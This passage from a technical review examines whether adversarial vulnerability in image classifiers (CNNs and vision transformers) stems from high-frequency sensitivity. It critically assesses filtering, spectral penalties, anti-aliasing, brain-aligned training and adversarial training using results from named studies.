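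Filtering the input can weaken adversarial examples made for an unprotected network, but an attacker can treat the filter and the classifier together as one classifier. Energy at the removed frequencies would have no effect, so the attacker uses only the frequencies that remain. For a simple low-pass filter, the linear approximation predicts that the smallest successful perturbation grows by a factor of $\|g\|_2/\|g_S\|_2$, where $g_S$ now contains the waves that pass through the filter. Using the rough estimate from ResNet-50 that these waves hold 40 per cent of the energy of $g$, removing everything above 0.06 cycles per pixel would make that perturbation only about 1.6 times as large. A filter that severe would also remove much of the detail the classifier needs.

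Yin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their heat maps. If unoptimised waves already cause many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies, an attacker who searches the low frequencies should find errors easily.

The rounding in JPEG makes the calculation less exact. It can erase a small change at any frequency, while a slightly larger change may push a pattern to the next rounding level. Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so random search is a fairer test of JPEG than a simple gradient attack.

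Guo and colleagues tested the boundary attack separately against JPEG at quality 75 and a defence that reduces every colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. They used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly after the transformation. The attack made no progress against either defence with ordinary noise, but low-frequency noise brought the typical change down to about 8 steps out of 255 within 30,000 queries. The attack used no information about which transformation the defender had chosen.

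Compression slowed the attack but did not stop it. Against the undefended network, the attack needed a median of only 1,128 queries to find a perturbation of that size. Both defences had looked much stronger than they were because the original attack failed.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks with transformers, the two main types of image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet, and the transformers were ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. The experiments also used CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

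They made adversarial examples with FGSM, 20 steps of PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The first three had an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and the last used the l2 norm. They then removed the high frequencies from the ordinary and adversarial images, gradually raised the cut-off, and measured accuracy at each stage.

For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the PGD examples was almost the same as on ordinary images when the filter left only the lowest frequencies. A gap opened as middle and high frequencies returned. Accuracy on ordinary images kept rising, while accuracy on the PGD examples peaked at around 40 per cent and then fell to 0. For transformers, the gap was already 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, and it widened rapidly as higher frequencies returned. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns with the other datasets and attacks.

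Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fool convolutional networks mainly through middle and high frequencies, and transformers mainly through low and middle frequencies. This agrees with Ortega Caro and colleagues, who found that perturbations against transformers had more low-frequency energy on CIFAR-10.

The filtering test can miss the effect of low-frequency perturbations, though, because the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial images can't be larger than the accuracy on ordinary images. If a network can barely recognise heavily blurred photographs, perturbations can't reduce its accuracy much further, so low-frequency ones will look harmless. Transformers might show a gap earlier simply because they cope better with blur. This could also explain why Chen and colleagues emphasise middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, while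 Maiya and colleagues found the strongest responses on that dataset at low to middle frequencies.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by swapping frequency bands between each ordinary CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial version, so that no image loses its detail. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image caused most of the damage for a ResNet-18 with standard training, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This is stronger evidence about the convolutional networks, but the reported test did not include transformers.

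Chen and colleagues also suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but their results give this defence limited support. Even at the best cut-off, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 60 per cent of the filtered PGD examples, and the attack did not account for the filter. An attacker who accounted for it could concentrate on the frequencies it lets through.

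## Do networks become robust when their high-frequency sensitivity is reduced?

Reducing high-frequency sensitivity mostly does not make networks robust. Researchers have reduced it by changing the training images, the filters and the gradient. The resulting networks are often more robust to blur, noise or single waves, but a strong attack can usually still fool them using other frequencies. The larger gains in robustness come mainly from adversarial training, which doesn't target any particular frequency.

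The linear approximation used earlier for low-pass filters also gives an idea of what to expect here. If an intervention removes a share $s$ of the gradient's energy and leaves the rest unchanged, the smallest successful l2 perturbation grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

Removing half of the gradient's energy would make the smallest adversarial perturbation only 1.4 times as large. Making it ten times as large would require removing 99 per cent. If the gradient of a standard CIFAR-10 network is spread across frequencies as evenly as its PGD perturbations are, about 80 per cent of its energy is above 0.25 cycles per pixel. Removing that 80 per cent would make the smallest perturbation about 2.3 times as large, so the network would still be fairly easy to attack.

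Reducing a network's high-frequency sensitivity may also change the rest of its gradient, since a network that loses one source of information may respond more strongly to the others. A fair test therefore requires new adversarial examples computed for the changed network.

### Training on low-pass images

The most direct way to reduce high-frequency sensitivity is to remove fine detail from the training images. Bernhard and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images filtered to keep only the lowest frequencies, then made Fourier heat maps of the trained networks. The more detail the filter removed, the less sensitive the networks became to high-frequency waves.

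However, when the training images contained only frequencies up to 6 cycles per image (0.19 cycles per pixel), new adversarial perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies.

Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between an ordinary network and one trained on low-pass images. With stronger filtering, fewer examples transferred in either direction. They conclude that low-frequency features are mostly robust. This inference is doubtful because poor transfer shows only that the two networks have different weaknesses. A network can resist another network's adversarial examples and still be easy to attack directly.

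For their main tests of robustness, they used whole images and changed the loss instead. If $f(x)$ is the list of class scores for an image, $x^{\text{low}}$ its low-pass version and $x^{\text{high}}$ its high-pass version, the network minimises

$$L(x,y)+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{low}})\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x^{\text{high}})\|_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises the network if blurring the image changes its scores, and the $\lambda_2$ term does the same for removing the broad content.

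They then ran PGD against each network with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, and checked that the defence didn't just hide the gradient. The table shows the best accuracy under attack (%) among the cut-offs they tried. Small ImageNet is their own set of full-size photographs in ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Low-pass or high-pass term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 12 |
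| Small ImageNet | 0 | 36 |

With only the low-pass term, the method worked on SVHN but failed completely on the other two datasets. Even on SVHN, accuracy under attack fell from 41 per cent to 0 when the low-pass cut-off was raised from 6 cycles to 10. The method helped most on SVHN even though networks trained on it already have little high-frequency sensitivity, the least of the three datasets.

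The Small ImageNet result fits even less well with the idea that high frequencies are the cause. Accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 36 per cent when the network had to give consistent scores for high-pass images as well as low-pass ones. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that a constraint covering more of the spectrum suits images whose useful information is spread over many frequencies. However, 36 per cent was the best result from several settings, some of which gave no robustness.

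The failures may be partly because the low-pass term mainly limits the network's reliance on the fine detail in photographs. It compares a photograph with its own blurred version, so it trains the network to ignore that detail. An attacker can add much stronger fine patterns, and the loss does not directly control the network's response to them. Bernhard and colleagues show heat maps for the networks trained on low-pass images but not for those trained with this loss, so it is unclear how far the sensitivity of the latter fell.

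They also combined the two approaches, applying the low-pass term to CIFAR-10 images that had already lost their high frequencies. The best of these networks was 11 per cent accurate under PGD. The paper calls this slight but real robustness, though with ten classes, a classifier that always predicted the same class would score 10 per cent.

### Limiting the response to single waves

Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, tried to protect networks against the single Fourier attack by changing their filters. For each filter with weights $k(a,b)$ in one channel, their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

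$$\lambda\Big|\sum_{a,b}k(a,b)\Big|.$$

After each training step, the program shifts all the weights in a filter by the same small amount to bring their sum closer to zero. Weights can still be large as long as the positive and negative ones cancel, so this penalty is much looser than weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero.

The sum of a filter's weights is its response to a uniform patch, which has a frequency of zero. A Sobel filter responds strongly to stripes, but its weights already sum to zero, so Absum doesn't penalise it. Absum therefore seems an odd defence against waves, but Kanai and colleagues justify it by the inputs that later layers receive. After a layer sets its negative values to zero, all its outputs are zero or positive, so a perturbation can act partly as a uniform shift. A filter whose weights sum to zero cancels that shift.

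They compared Absum with a spectral norm constraint, which limits how much each convolutional layer can amplify any pattern. For the convolutions in their analysis, the most amplified pattern is a single wave, so the constraint limits sensitivity to waves more directly than Absum does. However, it took about ten times as long as Absum to run on small images. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training.

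| Training | Ordinary images | Worst single wave, 10/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.5 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Absum | 89.7 | 53.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Spectral norm constraint | 88.4 | 74.0 | 13.4 | 0.4 |

Kanai and colleagues chose the penalty's weight separately for each kind of test, so the Absum figures come from two different networks. The weight was 0.1 for the waves but only one ten-millionth for PGD, where the penalty can hardly have had any effect. The table doesn't show how the wave-resistant Absum network did under PGD. But they selected the best weight from a wide range, so stronger penalties presumably did no better against PGD.

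The spectral norm constraint provides a cleaner test because both results use the same limit. The network kept 74 per cent accuracy against the worst wave, but PGD reduced accuracy to 13.4 per cent with a budget less than half as large, and to almost zero at 8/255. PGD perturbations for this network were heavily concentrated at low frequencies, so the constraint had moved its sensitivity away from fine patterns. The network had become somewhat more robust, but far less than its performance on waves would suggest.

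PGD is much stronger than a single wave partly because it can combine many waves. Suppose the gradient's energy is spread evenly over 500 waves. At the same l2 norm, the best combination moves the margin about 22 (√500) times as far as any one wave. A network can therefore tolerate every wave in its heat map individually and still be very easy to fool with a mixture.

On CIFAR-10, both methods improved accuracy on adversarial examples made for another network. At 4/255, accuracy was 15.9 per cent with no penalty, 26.3 per cent with Absum and 48.9 per cent with the spectral norm constraint. Kanai and colleagues suggest that shared sensitivity to waves is one reason adversarial examples transfer. The SVHN results don't support this, because accuracy fell from 54.4 per cent with no penalty to 49.1 per cent with Absum and 46.4 per cent with the constraint.

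### Changing the spectrum of the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues turned their measure of Fourier sensitivity into a training penalty. To make a network insensitive to everything but low frequencies, they add

$$\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

to the loss for images $N$ pixels wide. Here $P_k$ is the share of the gradient's power in the ring $k$ cycles from zero frequency, so the penalty covers everything above about 0.17 cycles per pixel. Other versions favour middle or high frequencies, or spread the power evenly over all the rings.

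The penalty moved the gradient's power to the intended frequencies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. It also greatly reduced the networks' reliance on fine detail. On low-pass CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 18.6 per cent for a standard network, 67.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one and 78.3 per cent for one trained with the low-frequency version of the penalty. By this measure, the penalty reduced reliance on fine detail more than adversarial training did.

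The penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.9 to 87.1 per cent. Doubling its weight lowered accuracy further, to 84.6 per cent, without changing the gradient's spectrum. On the 25 ImageNet classes, the same penalty barely changed accuracy (84.6 against 84.4 per cent). This fits the earlier evidence that networks need high frequencies more for small photographs than for large ones.

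None of this by itself makes a network robust to attacks, because the penalty controls only how the sensitivity is divided among frequencies, not how large it is.

In the tests with single waves at an l2 norm of 4, the low-frequency penalty raised average accuracy over all waves on CIFAR-10 from 31.5 to 47.5 per cent. Only about 9 per cent of the waves are in the low-frequency range, so if only those had reduced accuracy, the average would have stayed close to the network's 87.1 per cent on ordinary images. Strong waves at other frequencies evidently still caused many errors. The version that favoured middle frequencies did better, at 54.3 per cent.

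The paper doesn't report accuracy under adversarial attack, the most important figure for this question. It does show that the spectra of PGD perturbations shifted with the networks' sensitivities. For example, when a network was trained to favour middle frequencies, most of the perturbations' energy was at those frequencies. These results are good evidence that training with the penalty can determine which frequencies an attack will use, but they provide no evidence that it makes the attack harder.

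### Networks built to avoid aliasing

A network can also reduce the effect of fine patterns by blurring its internal grids before it shrinks them, so that high frequencies don't turn into low ones. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* placed fixed blur filters at key points and reported better accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs. This is useful for cameras in bad conditions, but such corruptions aren't chosen to exploit a network's weak points, as an attacker's changes would be.

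*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* changed classifiers' layers to reduce aliasing without any extra training, and reports that this alone made the classifiers more robust to attacks. Combining the changes with adversarial training gave better results against l2 attacks than adversarial training alone, with little or no loss against l-infinity attacks.

Aliasing therefore probably contributes to the problem. But a blur that prevents aliasing leaves lower frequencies largely intact, and an attacker can use those. Adversarial training still helped these networks, which also suggests that aliasing is only one of several causes.

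### The cost under fog and contrast changes

Reducing high-frequency sensitivity can make a network worse at handling other kinds of damage. Yin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Shot noise is the random graininess of a photograph taken in poor light. The "low-pass filter" row gives results for a network with high frequencies removed from every image it receives.

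| Training | Ordinary images | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast change | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 68 | 73 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 79 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 82 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Low-pass filter | 92 | 74 | 89 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 88 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Gaussian-noise training raised accuracy under shot noise from 68 to 92 per cent but lowered it under fog from 90 to 72 per cent and under contrast change from 82 to 57 per cent. Adversarial training and the low-pass filter had similar effects. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies of the corruptions. Noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. A network that learns to ignore fine detail must depend more on the broad content of the picture,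 which fog and contrast changes disturb.

The pattern also appeared on ImageNet. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy from 43 to 68 per cent under shot noise but lowered it from 57 to 47 per cent under fog.

The average over all corruptions hides this trade-off. Gaussian-noise training improved that average by 6 points. An alternative score divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error, then averages the results. Gaussian-noise training improved this score only from 100 to 98, and adversarial training worsened it to 108. The score gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the standard network handles well, such as fog, because a few more mistakes there can double the error.

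Yin and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness to fog the way noise training fixes the weakness to noise. They measured how much energy fog adds at each frequency, generated random noise with the same spectrum and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse in fog. In the lightest fog, its accuracy was 91 per cent, compared with 96 for the standard network. In the thickest, it was 46 per cent, compared with 74.

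So the spectrum of a corruption doesn't determine whether training on it will help. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that fog fades the scene behind it as well as adding a pattern to the photograph, and training on random noise with the same spectrum doesn't teach a network to recognise a faded object.

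Results from Krishnamachari and colleagues also cast doubt on a purely frequency-based explanation. On their 25 ImageNet classes, adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog from 44.6 to 13.7 per cent, while a strong version of their low-frequency penalty raised it slightly, to 46.7 per cent. Under contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 40.9 to 18.5 per cent, while the penalty raised it to 46.6 per cent. Both methods made the networks mostly sensitive to low frequencies, so some other effect of adversarial training must account for much of the lost accuracy.

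AutoAugment avoided the trade-off on CIFAR-10-C by varying the training images in many ways instead of adding one kind of noise. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast adjustments because the benchmark includes both, and AutoAugment still did better than standard training on all but one corruption.

### Do people's frequencies make networks robust?

Small adversarial perturbations that fool networks have little effect on people, so perhaps networks would be more robust if they used the same frequencies as people. Subramanian and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies people need to recognise objects, and found that they mainly need a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Noise in this "human channel" severely impaired recognition, while noise outside it had little effect. Networks used a wider and more variable range of frequencies,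 and how they used the channel correlated with their adversarial robustness.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this correlation is causal. It starts with seven networks from the group's earlier work. Each was trained to classify images and also to make one of its last layers respond like one area of a person's visual system, as recorded in brain scans. The area was different for each network. Networks that matched later stages of visual processing were more robust to PGD, while control networks that matched random signals or the brain's responses to the wrong images did not show these gains.

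To see which frequencies each network used, Shao and colleagues attacked it with PGD and measured the spectrum of the successful perturbations. They call this measure "reliance", but it is closer to sensitivity. They compared each frequency band's share of the energy with the network's gain in robustness over an ordinary network. The correlations below are rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and −1 means they are exactly opposite.

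| Frequency band (cycles per pixel) | Correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 0.016 | 0.87 |
| 0.031 to 0.063 | −0.67 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.81 |

All the networks trained on brain data had less energy in the highest band than the ordinary network, which on its own seems to support the high-frequency explanation. But robustness didn't simply increase as energy moved to lower frequencies, because energy in the 0.031–0.063 band was negatively correlated with robustness.

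These figures also have two limitations. They come from only ten networks, seven trained on brain data and three controls. The bands are also not independent, because their shares must add up to 100 per cent, so a network with less energy in the highest band must have more in at least one other band.

Shao and colleagues therefore changed the frequencies directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and altered 30 or 50 per cent of the training images by phase scrambling. This keeps the strength of every wave in the image but shifts some of the waves at random, destroying the structure they create together. If $\phi$ is a wave's original phase, $\phi_r$ a random one and $M$ a number between 0 and 1, the new phase is the angle of

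$$M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}.$$

The wave stays in place at $M=1$ and moves to a completely random position at $M=0$. The researchers set $M$ close to 1 only in a chosen band, so only that band carried useful information in the altered images. Unlike blurring, this changes which frequencies are informative without changing the image's spectrum.

They trained five networks for each setting and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They measured the new perturbations and confirmed that sensitivity had moved towards the chosen bands. But networks trained to use the human channel became less robust, and those trained with more scrambled images did worse. Networks trained to use both the human channel and the lowest frequencies were also less robust than ordinary ones.

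Networks trained to use low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. The paper's results section reports small gains for these networks, but according to its methods section, all the altered networks were comparable to or worse than the ordinary one. Their sensitivity had shifted much further than that of the networks trained on brain data, yet they gained much less robustness. If the shift had caused the robustness of the networks trained on brain data, the low-frequency networks should have gained more.

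The printed settings for the human-channel test centre the preserved band at $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 cycles per image, with $M$ falling to one half at 16 and 32 cycles. The band with the correlation of 0.98 runs from 28 to 56 cycles. If the researchers used the settings as printed, they mostly preserved the octave below the one they wanted to test. The error may only be in the description, since they report that sensitivity rose in the intended range. The error would not affect the low-frequency tests, which are more relevant to whether high-frequency sensitivity causes vulnerability.

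In a further test, networks became less robust when only the human channel was scrambled, but they lost more robustness when only frequencies below 0.016 cycles per pixel were scrambled. Low-frequency structure therefore seems to help, even though making networks depend on it more produces little extra robustness.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain data improve robustness by changing how a network arranges images internally. In their earlier work, these networks grouped images of the same class more tightly and separated the classes more cleanly. Features that remain stable when an object moves or changes appearance would help with this, and such features may happen to lie at certain frequencies. The networks with altered frequencies provide some support for this, because their internal responses became hardly more similar to the brain's. This shows that the frequency shift alone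 doesn't reproduce the effect of the brain data, but not that the internal arrangement causes the robustness.

Shao and colleagues also discuss a study by Li and colleagues in which a fixed low-pass layer at the front of a network improved adversarial robustness. They point out that such a layer also changes the gradient that white-box attacks follow, so it is hard to tell whether the network has become more robust or the attack less effective.

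### Adversarial training and the current state of robustness

Adversarial training remains the standard defence, and frequency plays no part in its objective, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ across all frequencies. If the network becomes insensitive to fine patterns, the next perturbations will contain broader ones, and the network has to learn to resist those too. A fixed penalty on high frequencies doesn't adapt like this. The shift to low-frequency sensitivity on CIFAR-10 is therefore a side effect of adversarial training.

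In experiments by Kanai and colleagues, adversarial training alone gave 48.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.4 per cent for the network with the spectral norm constraint. Later work has reached higher accuracy under attack with larger networks and more training images, but it still uses adversarial training.

Adding frequency penalties to adversarial training has had mixed results. Absum raised accuracy from 48.8 to 49.4 per cent, which is no better than ordinary weight decay. Kanai and colleagues trained only one network for each setting. Absum helped more on MNIST, where accuracy at the largest attack budget rose from 84.9 to 90.8 per cent.

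Bernhard and colleagues found larger gains with their consistency terms. On SVHN, the two terms together raised accuracy under PGD from 54 to 66 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only one point. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass term alone raised accuracy under attack from 55 to 60 per cent without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. This term trains the network to give the same scores when only fine detail remains, so it encourages the use of high frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that it may help because adversarial training has already pushed the network strongly towards low frequencies.

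In 2026, Shao and colleagues still describe convolutional networks as "strikingly vulnerable" to nearly invisible perturbations. Adversarial training reduces this vulnerability only within limits. The network of Kanai and colleagues that reached 48.8 per cent at its training budget of 8/255 fell to 14.5 per cent when the budget doubled.
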